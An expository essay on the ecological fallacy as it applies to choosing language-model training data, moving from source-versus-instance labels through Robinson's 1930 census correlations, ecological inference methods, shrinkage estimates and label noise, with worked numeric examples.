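# The ecological fallacy in AI training data: when the quality of a source stands in for the quality of each example

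## Judging a training example by its source

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. Social scientists and epidemiologists have argued about it for decades, mostly over census tables and disease rates. It is also relevant to how developers choose training examples for language models. A developer might have a million answers from one well-regarded model and want to train a smaller model on them. The developer can have each answer judged, or keep them all on the grounds that the model that wrote them is good.

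Judging each response takes time or computation that keeping them all does not. A person who spends two minutes on each response needs about 33,000 hours, or more than sixteen working years, to judge a million of them. An AI judge (a language model that rates or compares responses) works far faster, but the model has to run again for every rating, and some of the ratings will be wrong.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *OpenThoughts* while building an open set of 1.2 million worked answers in mathematics, code and science. In smaller trials, they generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter separately, trained a student model on 31,600 of the answers it kept, and compared the students' average scores on eight benchmarks. In mathematics, the student averaged 40.0 when a GPT model verified each answer, 41.6 when half the answers were discarded at random, and 41.9 when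 all were kept. A few filters did better in code and science, but none beat keeping everything by enough to justify the lost data, so the team dropped answer filtering. They based this decision on answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1, but applied it to a final set whose answers came from another, QwQ-32B.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes a contrasting result. Its developers applied stricter checks to each example, which cut the pool from about 1.83 million examples to about 1.15 million, and the average score on six benchmarks rose from 67.98 to 68.83. The gain was small and uneven (the score on one mathematics benchmark fell by two points), but it came with 37.5 percent less data. Checking examples one by one therefore helps only in some cases, and both teams had to train models to find out whether it did in theirs.

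A source is whatever produced or published a set of examples, such as a website, a model, an annotator or a pool of annotators. An instance is one example, such as a page, a response or a verdict. A source label is a quality label that an instance gets only because of its source. An instance judgment is a quality label that a person or a program gives an instance after examining it.

### Where the choice arises

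Developers train a language model in stages, and the choice between the two kinds of label comes up at nearly all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful guide to these stages because it was published with the data and code for every stage of one model family. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It then goes through shorter training runs on more carefully selected material and on long documents. Post-training then turns it into a model that answers questions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, everything up to post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

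Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, too many for people to judge each page. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how developers moved from listing good sites to scoring pages from large web crawls. Both methods are still in use. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the pretraining mix of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The mix included web pages that a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages, ranked in the top 10 percent. It also included Wikipedia and scientific papers from arXiv as named collections.

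The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, says SFT needs examples "that show what a good response looks like". Labeling an example at this stage means deciding whether to keep it, since the model will copy whatever stays. The opening example belongs to this stage. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes judging part of the data example by example instead of by source. An AI judge scored the helpfulness and safety of each example that did not involve extended reasoning, and the developers removed those with low scores.

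A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on such pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *WildTrace* (2026) represents each training item as a question, a preferred response and a less-preferred response, without the reason for the preference. A preference based on a careful reading therefore has the same effect in training as one based on the name of the model.

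Developers can label responses as chosen or rejected by judging each one. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) scores several candidate responses to each prompt, then takes the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected. It discards ties and pairs that differ in length by more than 100 words. An alternative that takes less work is to have a strong model and a weak model answer the same prompt and mark the strong model's response as chosen without reading either.

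People who download a dataset usually also take over its labels, along with whatever those labels were based on. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, reports experiments on the public preference set that accompanies Olmo 3, which has nearly 260,000 pairs. The researchers set aside 1,300 pairs for validation and trained on the rest with no further filtering, which is ordinary practice.

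Preference pairs are also used to train a reward model, which learns to score responses and whose scores then steer further training. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) explains that PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, requires pairs for the reward model and then fresh responses for that model to score, while DPO requires only the pairs. A bad label can do more damage through a reward model, because the model will apply what it learned to responses that were never in the dataset. That may be why some developers still pay for human judgment at this stage. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), human annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts.

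Source labels are appealing mostly because they are cheap and fast, but also because sometimes no competent judge is available. If a model writes a long proof in a narrow field, the people who could check it may be few and busy, while anyone can look up the model's record on problems with known answers. Researchers who study populations face a similar problem. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* gives, as the first reason for working with group figures, that data linking one person's exposure to that same person's outcome are often unavailable.

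### Three inferences under one name

According to *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019), the sociologist Hanan Selvin seems to have coined the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958, though the idea is older. Writers have since broadened the term. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014) write in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* that it seems to cover several different biases, which may be why so many authors struggle to define it precisely. For training data, it helps to distinguish three inferences.

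One form of the fallacy is to judge a single example by its source's average. With training data, someone might reason that because a model's responses are nearly always correct, this response is correct. Logicians call this the fallacy of division, the step from what is true of a whole to what is true of its parts. *Appendix F*, from a social-science textbook, gives the example that most people like *Star Wars*, so Sally likes *Star Wars*, and describes this version of the error as easy to spot. It is easy to spot in a single case like Sally's, but harder when a script makes the same inference a million times and nobody checks the individual examples.

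It is also a mistake to assume that a correlation across sources holds within each source. If websites with longer articles are more accurate, it doesn't follow that the longer articles on any one website are its more accurate ones. Kurz explains the error with an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster tend to make fewer typos, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one person who speeds up will make more typos. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. Across typists on a single occasion, the correlation between speed and typos was about −0.70, while the correlations within individual typists clustered around +0.3.

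Group averages reveal little about the relationship within each group. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, simulated five groups whose averages lay close to a rising line, with a correlation of about 0.95. They then generated two versions of the individual data, with a correlation inside every group of +0.87 in one and −0.87 in the other. The group averages were identical in both, so someone who saw only the averages could not have told which version it was. The sociologist W. S. Robinson made this form of the error famous in 1950 with figures from the US census.

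The last inference goes from "A is better on average than B" to "this response by A is better than that one by B". For example, someone labeling training data might mark the larger model's response as chosen because that model has the higher benchmark score. Here even the weaker claim, that A's response is *probably* better, can be false. Suppose model A earns 10 points on three responses in ten and 5 points on the others, while model B earns 6 points every time. A has the higher average, 6.5, but if someone draws one response from each model at random, B's will be better seven times out of ten. Real models are rarely this lopsided, and the model with the higher average usually does win more than half the comparisons. But labeling by source still gives the wrong label for every comparison that model loses.

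One of these errors can occur without the other. If every response by A were better than every response by B, all the preference labels would be right, but half of A's responses could still be false. The pairs would then be good for DPO, while A's responses would be poor material for SFT.

### The reverse error

The individualistic fallacy, also known as the atomistic fallacy, is the mistake of inferring what is true of a group from what is true of individuals. Friendly and colleagues illustrate it with heart disease. If richer people within each country die of it less often, it doesn't follow that richer countries have less of it, because national wealth may bring a diet that raises the rate for everybody. In *Revisiting the Robinson Fallacy*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reexamined Robinson's census data and concluded that researchers have to guard against this error as well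 as the ecological fallacy, which Robinson had made famous.

The reverse error is to infer the effect of a whole training set from the quality of each example, as in "Every response in this set looks harmless, so a model trained on the set will be harmless." For example, a set might contain ten thousand prompts, each answered with a polite refusal that gives a defensible reason. A reviewer who reads the responses one at a time will pass them all, but a model trained only on this set may well refuse far too much. The fault is the proportion of refusals, which isn't a property of any one response. Loney and Nagelkerke make the same point about societies, where whether a person lives in a democracy is a fact that exists only at the level of the whole.

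Loney and Nagelkerke also argue that group-level evidence can be more accurate than individual-level evidence, even when the question is about individuals. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets are probably more careful people, so comparing them with bareheaded cyclists mixes up the effects of helmets and temperament. A law requiring helmets gives people a reason to wear one that is unrelated to temperament, so comparing injuries before and after the law could isolate the helmet's effect. This works only if the law affects injuries through helmets alone, and Loney and Nagelkerke concede that their Australian example seems to violate this condition, because the law apparently discouraged many children from cycling. There is a loose parallel with training data. If an AI judge favors long, confident answers, its ratings of individual responses will have a bias that a model's score on problems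 with known answers avoids.

### Forecasts and observations

Using a source as evidence is not in itself a fallacy. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, complained that public health researchers had become afraid of group-level studies, and proposed that an ecological fallacy exists only under three conditions: the results come from group data, someone applies them to individuals, and individual data contradict them. If only the first two hold, Idrovo would have researchers say that a relationship is possible and needs further study. This is a useful check on calling every inference from an average a fallacy. But the third condition is a weakness for training data, because a developer who never examines individual examples will never have data that contradict the label, and so could never commit the fallacy.

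A source's record supports a forecast about its next example, and the error seems to lie in treating that forecast as an observation. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a model's responses and finds 95 percent of them correct. The developer can then sensibly give any unchecked response a 95 percent chance of being correct, and should expect about 50,000 wrong responses in a million. If the developer labels all million "correct", about 50,000 of those labels will be false, and nothing in the labels will show which ones. Anyone who later uses them to measure the model's accuracy will get 100 percent.

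A forecast also gives way to better evidence. A developer who treats the source as evidence will discard a response that breaks off mid-sentence, whichever model wrote it. But a judgment of the individual response shouldn't always override the source. If a judge errs on one in five of the same million responses, at the same rate for good and bad ones, it will catch 40,000 of the 50,000 bad responses but also discard 190,000 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a bad example harms training compared with the loss of a good one.

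Some decisions about training data don't require a claim about any single example. Guha and colleagues compared sources of questions by training a student model on each source and testing it. For code, drawing questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, against 36.4 when they spread the same number of questions over sixteen sources. Because they measured and chose whole sources, they didn't need to infer anything about individual questions. They then judged questions one at a time within the chosen sources, by estimated difficulty or by the length of a model's answer, and this improved the results again. They also kept all the answers, because students trained on the full set did as well as any others. That result supports keeping the full set, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer is correct. A preference pair does require a claim about individual examples,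 because it labels one particular response "chosen" and another "rejected".

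## The 1930 census: group figures that mislead about individuals

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often studied individual behavior using figures about places. They correlated a district's crime rate or vote with the makeup of its population, because nobody had the same facts for each person. W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), argued that such a correlation can't substitute for one computed on individuals. The 1930 US census made it possible to test this, because for a few questions it had figures for both areas and individuals.

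### Two correlations that disagree

The census figures covered about 97 million people aged ten and over. For each of the country's nine census divisions, Robinson took the percentage of people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.946. This is an ecological correlation, which is computed from group rates instead of data on individuals. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203.

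The gap between the races was large despite the smaller figure. About 16 percent of Black people were illiterate, against less than 3 percent of white people. The figure is smaller because most people of both races could read, and most of those who couldn't were white. Even if every illiterate person in the country had been Black, the correlation across individuals would have been only 0.63. The regional percentages give a correlation of 0.95, which was arithmetically impossible for individuals.

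With foreign birth, even the sign was wrong.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine divisions | States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, even though immigrants were about three times as likely as native-born people to be illiterate (10 percent against 3). This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate, and few went to the South, where illiteracy was high. Their arrival raised a state's illiteracy rate a little, but not enough to offset the state's lower starting rate.

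In 2011 Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the correlation of −0.526 should be −0.46, which still has the opposite sign to the correlation among individuals.

### Between groups and within them

Robinson explained the disagreement with an equation. Rearranged, it splits the correlation across individuals into a part from differences between groups and a part from differences inside them:

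r = √(b × c) × E + √((1 − b) × (1 − c)) × W

Here r is the correlation between two properties, X and Y, across all individuals. E is the ecological correlation, weighted by group size. W is the correlation within groups, calculated by subtracting each group's average from its members' values and pooling the results. The share of the variance in X that lies between groups is b, and the same share for Y is c.

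Suppose three websites have three pages each, and someone has scored every page out of 10.

| Site | Length and score of each page | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 words: 7; 600 words: 5; 800 words: 3 | 600 | 5 |
| B | 500 words: 8; 700 words: 6; 900 words: 4 | 700 | 6 |
| C | 600 words: 9; 800 words: 7; 1,000 words: 5 | 800 | 7 |

Sites with longer pages have better pages on average, so E is +1. On every site the longer pages are worse, so W is −1. Only a fifth of the variance in both length and score lies between sites, so b and c are both 0.2. The equation gives r = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A developer who relied only on the site averages and kept the longest page from each site would keep the worst one. But a developer who had to take one whole site would be right to take C.

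The equation implies that E can equal a positive r only if W is at least as large as r. Robinson thought this practically never happens, because a correlation inside a fairly uniform group is "certainly not larger" than in the whole population. The census figures on foreign birth are a counterexample. E is negative there and r is 0.118, so W must be larger than 0.118. Still, Robinson's main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. Someone who has only group figures knows E but not W, and so can't work out r.

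E also depends on where the group boundaries lie. Merging the states into nine divisions strengthened both of Robinson's correlations, mostly because it averaged away differences among people. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, gives a more extreme example, a simulated map on which two quantities have a correlation of 0.35 at the finest scale. Huang grouped the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones in different ways and got zone-level correlations from −0.95 to +1.00. Huang searched deliberately for those extremes, and also proves that the error stays small when little of the variation is inside the zones. But a developer who groups the same web pages by domain, by section or by author could also get a different correlation each time.

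### What the totals can establish

Group totals limit what can be true of individuals. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out these limits in 1953. Suppose that 60 percent of a site's pages are long and 70 percent are good. Out of 100 pages, only 40 are short, so at least 30 of the 70 good pages must be long. At most, all 60 long pages are good. So between 50 and 100 percent of the long pages are good, without any assumptions beyond these two percentages.

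The range is often too wide to be useful. On the same site, between 25 and 100 percent of the short pages are good, so the totals don't show whether long pages are better than short ones. The range narrows as a group becomes more uniform. If 95 percent of the pages were long, between 68 and 74 percent of them would be good. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* improves on these bounds by assuming that the rate for each kind of individual changes linearly with that kind's share of the group. It tests the approach on 8,430 datasets with known answers.

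Getting a single number instead of a range requires stronger assumptions. Leo Goodman's regression, also from 1953, assumes constancy, meaning that the proportion of long pages that are good is the same on every site, and so is the proportion of short pages that are good. Plotting each site's share of good pages against its share of long pages then gives a straight line. Extending the line to a hypothetical site with only long pages gives the proportion of long pages that are good. The method still works if the two proportions vary somewhat from site to site, as long as the variation is unrelated to the share of long pages. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, note that Goodman warned against taking constancy for granted.

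Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, use an invented example of two polling stations to show how badly the method can fail. At the first station, 20 percent of the eligible voters are men and turnout is 70 percent. At the second, 60 percent are men and turnout is 40 percent. Goodman's line through these two points puts turnout at 10 percent for men and 85 percent for women. But the men in the example vote at a higher rate than the women at both stations, 75 percent to 69 percent at the first and 50 percent to 25 percent at the second. The constancy assumption fails because both sexes vote less at the station with more men. This failure can't be detected from the totals, because the errors around a fitted regression line are always uncorrelated with the group shares, whether or not the assumption is true.

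Real elections produce the same pattern. In 1968 George Wallace ran for president on a segregationist platform, and in North Carolina he did best in the counties with the most Black residents. White voters supported him more heavily where more of their neighbors were Black. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a survey in which only 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Someone who inferred individual votes from the county results would wrongly conclude that Black voters preferred Wallace.

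### King's method and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. His method lets the unknown rates differ from place to place, assumes that they follow a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and keeps each rate inside its Duncan–Davis bounds. In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, King endorsed a reviewer's description of the method as a combination of those bounds with Goodman's regression. It can't give impossible answers, which is a clear advantage. When Kuriwaki and McCartan fitted Goodman's regression to precincts in a Wisconsin congressional district, it implied that 102 percent of Donald Trump's voters had also voted for the Republican candidate for the House.

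In 1998, the statistician David Freedman and three co-authors tested King's method on several datasets for which they had the individual answers. As Gnaldi and colleagues recount, it gave essentially the same estimates as Goodman's regression, and both were far from the truth. Adding variables to the model helped only if they were the right ones, and King's diagnostics were little help in finding them. In a later study of voter registration in New Orleans, however, Liu found that King's method with added variables did best.

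Kuriwaki and McCartan explain why the two methods so often agree. King's model draws the rates for every place from one distribution, whatever the place's makeup, so it rests on the same constancy assumption as Goodman's. They tested both methods on public records of the race and party registration of 5.1 million North Carolina voters. Of these voters, 19.5 percent of white voters and 73.8 percent of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points from precinct totals. One reason is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the line. Ansolabehere and Rivers, in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, had shown mathematically that the method exaggerates the difference between groups when they are more united where they are more concentrated.

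Kuriwaki and McCartan propose assuming constancy only among places that are alike in other respects, such as income, age and distance from a city. If that weaker assumption holds, the outcome must still be linear in the group shares, so the form of that relationship doesn't have to be guessed. In North Carolina this reduced the error by about 6 points, but most of the error remained. The number of variables one can add is also limited, because if places that match on all of them have nearly the same racial makeup, there is too little variation left to estimate anything.

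Kuriwaki and McCartan also describe an alternative to constancy, the neighborhood model of Freedman and colleagues, which assumes that everyone in a neighborhood behaves alike, whatever their group. For a website, this would mean that long and short pages are equally likely to be good. Anyone who labels pages by source in effect adopts this model, since every page gets its site's rating.

### Learning from label proportions

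Machine learning has its own form of the problem, called learning from label proportions. The training data come in groups, or "bags", and the developer knows what share of each bag's instances is positive, but not which ones. The goal is to classify single instances. With websites, the developer might know from a survey that 70 percent of site A's pages and 40 percent of site B's are good, and also have the full text of every page. The text can reveal differences among pages on the same site, which gives the developer much more to work with than Robinson's contemporaries had.

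A common approach is to train the classifier until its average prediction for each bag matches the known share, but many different classifiers can meet that condition. One could identify the site from its layout or house style, then give every page on A a 0.7 and every page on B a 0.4. It would match both shares exactly but couldn't tell a good page from a bad one on the same site. The method can learn more than the source only if the features that mark a good page predict quality in roughly the same way from one bag to the next. This is Goodman's assumption again, but here a developer can test it by judging a few hundred pages individually.

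### When individual figures mislead

Individual data can mislead too. For the three websites, the correlation across all nine pages is −0.6, but within each site it is −1. Someone who had all nine pages but no record of which site each came from would underestimate how much worse the longer pages on a site are.

Subramanian and colleagues found a similar problem in Robinson's own data. They fitted a two-level model to the 1930 census, with race and nativity at the individual level and Jim Crow school segregation laws at the state level. The states' illiteracy rates differed by more than the mix of people living in them could explain. Once the model allowed for differences among states, the associations between race or nativity and illiteracy became considerably weaker. According to an article from Harvard Medical School, illiteracy was higher in the Jim Crow states among both white and Black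 people, and the laws affected Black people more. Robinson took his data from page 1219 of the census, two pages before the figures on how Black and white illiteracy varied by state.

None of this makes Robinson's warning wrong. The Harvard article quotes the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who said in a commentary on the reanalysis that readers had overinterpreted Robinson "to mean the only sensible analysis is to use individual-level data". Another commentator, Oakes, was more critical, but Subramanian and colleagues replied that Oakes got the same finding after rerunning the analysis with more facts about each person's social and economic position.

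Parker and Spinnewijn, in *Explaining the Atomistic versus Ecological Fallacies in SES-Health Gradients* (2026), measured both errors in one dataset of 8.43 million Dutch residents. They compared income with an index of chronic disease weighted by the risk of death. An extra €10,000 of income went with a 6.2 percent lower index when they used only neighborhood averages, and a 2.5 percent lower index when they used only individual incomes. When they put both in one model, the difference was about 2.1 percent for a person's own income and 4.2 percent for the neighborhood's. The estimate from individual incomes alone was therefore also too high, by about a quarter, because people with higher incomes tend to live in richer neighborhoods, so it included part of the neighborhood difference.

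The 4.2 percent is uncertain. It fell to 2.0 percent when Parker and Spinnewijn added each person's wealth, household type, work status and whether they were born abroad. Some of the apparent neighborhood effect may therefore come from facts about residents that nobody recorded.

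## How far a source's average predicts one example

How much a group's average reveals about one of its members depends on how much the members differ. A simple model makes this precise by treating the quality of an instance as its source's mean plus a deviation:

quality = source mean + deviation

If a website's pages average 70 points out of 100 and one of them deserves 78, that page's deviation is +8. Deviations within a source average zero, so the variance of quality across all instances (the average squared distance from the overall mean) is the variance between sources plus the variance within them. The share that lies between sources is

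share = variance between sources / (variance between sources + variance within sources)

The b and c in the census equation were shares of this kind. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls this share eta squared, the proportion of the variation associated with group membership.

The share of variance in quality that lies between sources limits how well any source label can predict the quality of a single example. Every example from a source gets the same label, so even a label that matches each source's mean exactly explains none of the variance within sources. The correlation between label and quality therefore can't exceed the square root of that share.

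Suppose source A has a mean quality score of 70, source B has a mean of 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10. If a dataset contains equal numbers of examples from each, the variance is 25 between sources and 100 within them, so source accounts for 20 percent of the total variance. The correlation between the source label and an example's quality is therefore at most 0.45. Someone who guessed 65 for every example would have a typical error of 11.2 points, and guessing the source's mean instead would reduce that to 10.

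### The share depends on what one measures

Epidemiologists have measured such shares for groups of people. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* grouped people by combinations of social characteristics and found that 12.4 percent of the variance in body mass index lay between the groups. The group averages differed enough to matter for public health, but they predicted any one person's body mass index poorly.

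The same groups can predict one outcome well and another hardly at all. Merlo, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *An Original Stepwise Multilevel Logistic Regression Analysis of Discriminatory Accuracy*, studied 43,291 patients in 218 neighborhoods of Malmö, Sweden. They first predicted two outcomes from each person's age, sex and income, then added the neighborhood. Adding it raised accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.90 for whether a person saw a private or a public doctor, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. It made almost no difference for whether the person took psychotropic drugs. Similarly, websites could well differ a lot in formatting but little in accuracy, so a site's grade for one quality may be useless for another.

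A single feature of a source predicts an example less well than the identity of the source does. In Malmö, the odds of seeing a private doctor were 3.5 times as high in rich neighborhoods as in poor ones, but neighborhood income accounted for only 11 percent of the variation between neighborhoods. Training data labels based on a model's size or a website's prestige call for similar caution, since two sources that share such a feature can still have very different averages.

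An estimate of the share of variation that lies between sources is usually too high when it uses only a few examples per source, because the sources' averages also differ by chance. With 20 identical sources and five examples from each, the estimate would average about 19 percent, although the true share is zero. Lakens describes a correction that lowers the estimate from 26 to 21 percent in a small invented dataset.

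### Keeping or dropping a whole source

Suppose a developer wants only examples worth at least 60 points, and quality follows a bell curve within each source. Source A's mean is one standard deviation above 60, so about 16 percent of its examples fall below the cutoff. Source B's mean is exactly 60, so half of its examples are good. With 1,000 examples from each source, keeping all of A and dropping all of B keeps about 159 bad examples and discards 500 good ones. Treating every example from A as good and every example from B as bad is correct for about 67 percent of them, which is no better than treating all 2,000 as good.

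Dropping B can still be the right decision for a developer who knows only which source each example came from. Training on all of B does net harm if a bad example hurts more than a good one helps, while A is worth keeping unless a bad example hurts more than about five times as much as a good one helps. Between those limits, the developer's best rule is to keep A and drop B.

Raising the bar for "excellent" makes the source more useful for finding excellent examples but less accurate as a label for each example. At 85 points, about 7 percent of A and 0.6 percent of B pass. Excellent examples are then about eleven times as common in A, but a developer who labeled all of A "excellent" would be wrong about 93 percent of the time.

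### The chance that A's response beats B's

For a preference pair, what matters is the chance that a response from A is better than one from B. If both sources have the same spread and follow bell curves, that chance is

P(A beats B) = Φ( gap / (spread × √(2 × (1 − r))) )

The gap is the difference between the two means, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The correlation r measures how closely the two responses' qualities rise and fall together. It is zero if the responses are drawn independently, for example from different prompts. In that case, with a gap of 10 and a spread of 10, the chance is 76 percent, so labeling A's response "chosen" every time would mislabel about one pair in four.

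When two responses share a prompt, r is usually positive, because an easy prompt tends to improve both responses and a hard one tends to worsen both. The gap in means stays the same, but differences in prompt difficulty no longer obscure it.

| Gap in means (spread 10) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| 10 | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| 20 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

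Lakens illustrates the effect with invented ratings of two movies, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. If different people rated each movie, a random rating of the first has a 79 percent chance of beating a random rating of the second. If the same ten people rated both, with a correlation of 0.73 between their two ratings, the chance that a person prefers the first rises to 93 percent. Both percentages assume that ratings follow a bell curve. In the invented data, eight people preferred the first movie and two gave both the same score.

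Language models also tend to do badly on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) predicts that scores on benchmark questions will correlate positively even across unrelated models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. The variance of the difference would be about twice as large if the scores were uncorrelated, so the rule implies a correlation of roughly r = 0.5.

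When answers are marked only right or wrong, many pairs are ties. Suppose A answers 70 percent of questions correctly and B 60 percent. By Wang's rule, A alone would be right on about 16 percent of the questions and B alone on about 6 percent. On the other 78 percent, both would be right or both wrong, so labeling A's answer as better would have no basis in correctness.

Giving both models the same prompt also doesn't remove the randomness in each response. A model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. Wang found that this randomness typically added more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions did. Evaluators can average out the randomness in a benchmark by asking each question many times, but a preference pair has only one response from each model.

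The table also relies on the gap being the same for every kind of prompt. If A is better at mathematics and B at law, a label that always favors A could be wrong for most of the legal prompts. A developer can check for this by having a judge compare a sample of responses from A and B on each topic.

### Combining a source's mean with a score

A developer who has both a source's average and a judge's score for an instance can use both. Suppose the score equals the instance's true quality plus a random error. The best estimate of the quality then lies between the source's mean and the score:

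estimate = (1 − w) × source mean + w × score

w = variance within the source / (variance within the source + variance of the judge's errors)

This is called shrinkage, because it pulls the score toward the mean. An unusually high score is probably partly due to a lucky error, and the noisier the judge, the larger that part is likely to be. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) presents the formula as Kelley's regressed-score estimate of 1947, which estimates what a person really knows from one test. In Kelley's version, w is the test's reliability and the mean is the average score of all examinees.

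If the within-source spread is 10 and the judge's errors also have a spread of 10, w is 0.5. An item from A that scores 60 is then estimated at 65, and an item from B that scores 72 is estimated at 66, so B's item leads by 1 point instead of 12. If the spread of the judge's errors is half as large, w rises to 0.8 and most of the 12-point lead remains.

| | Judge noise 10 | Judge noise 5 |
|---|---|---|
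| Weight on the score (w) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A's item, scored 60 | 65 | 62 |
| B's item, scored 72 | 66 | 69.6 |
| Chance that B's item is better | 54% | 89% |

In both cases, a developer who chose by source alone would pick A's item, even though B's is more likely to be better.

The formula is exact when quality and errors both follow bell curves, and less reliable otherwise. In *Regressed Score Estimates*, Brennan (2022) also warns that the formula's assumption of a straight-line relationship conflicts with some traditional assumptions of test theory.

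The judge's noise is hard to measure. Running an AI judge several times on the same response and seeing how much the scores vary captures only part of it, because some errors stay the same from run to run with a given model and prompt, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out. A developer who relied on this method would set w too high. Comparing several judges reveals more. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), 34.4 percent of the variance in scores came from differences among the items being scored, 33.4 percent from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2 percent from disagreements about particular items. Comparing judges would still miss an error that they all share, which is one reason to check some scores against those of trained people.

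Citation researchers have debated the same choice. A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to its articles, and critics say that using it to judge a single article is an ecological fallacy. They also object that citations are so skewed that few articles come close to their journal's average. Waltman and Traag (2021), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, reply that an article's citation count is also only an indicator of its value, and their simulations show that either measure can be more accurate. Leydesdorff, commenting on an earlier version in 2017, noted that their answer to the skewness objection assumes that articles within a journal are fairly similar, so that a large share of the variance is between journals. Italy's national research evaluation used both measures. When they conflicted, it gave the journal more weight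 for recent articles and the citation count more weight for older ones. Shrinkage would also weight them this way, since a new article has had little time to collect citations.

### Good members of weak groups

Economists used this formula to study hiring. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, begins with a traveler who always eats outside the hotel without comparing restaurants first. The traveler will sometimes miss a better dinner at the hotel, but the rule is rational if comparing restaurants takes enough time or money and the hotel's dinner is worse at least half the time. Phelps then considers an employer who sees an applicant's test score and race, and who believes that social disadvantages have left Black applicants less qualified on average. If the test is equally accurate for both groups and qualifications vary by the same amount within each group, this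 employer will rate a Black applicant below a white applicant with the same score.

Aigner and Cain (1977) showed in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that when group averages really differ, an employer who shrinks scores toward them will be right about each group on average. But members of the weaker group will on average get lower estimates than equally able members of the stronger one. In the example with A and B, instances that truly deserve 75 points get an average estimate of 72.5 if they come from A and 67.5 if they come from B. The better judge's estimates average 74 and 72, which narrows the gap from 5 points to 2, but only perfect measurement would close it.

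Aigner and Cain don't count this as economic discrimination, because employers pay each worker according to expected productivity. They also doubt that such models explain much of the discrimination in real labor markets, but they still call the resulting inequality "profoundly disturbing". Phelps wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". When good pages are excluded because they come from weak sites, their authors can lose readers or recognition, and a model trained without those pages may miss what only they cover.

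Groups with the same average can also fare differently if the judge is less accurate for one of them. Suppose responses in English and in Yoruba both have a mean quality of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a developer keeps those whose estimated quality is above 70. The judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5 in English and 20 in Yoruba. About 16 percent of the responses in each language have a true quality above 70, but the developer will keep 13 percent of the English ones and only about 1 percent of the Yoruba ones. The judge's Yoruba scores contain so little information that shrinkage puts nearly all the estimates below 70. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme version, in which a test that provides no information about one group's members leaves all of them unemployed. The remedy in both cases is a more accurate assessment of that group's members, because the group's average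 doesn't cause the problem.

### Random and systematic label errors

Some wrong labels do little harm in training. Suppose good instances should be labeled +1 and bad ones −1, and a fraction e of the labels flip at random. The average label is then (1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e for a good instance and −(1 − 2e) for a bad one. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, these averages keep the right sign, but the training signal shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original strength. With 24 percent of labels wrong, 52 percent of the signal remains, and a model needs very roughly four times as many examples to learn the same pattern equally well. The signal disappears when half the labels are wrong and reverses when more than half are.

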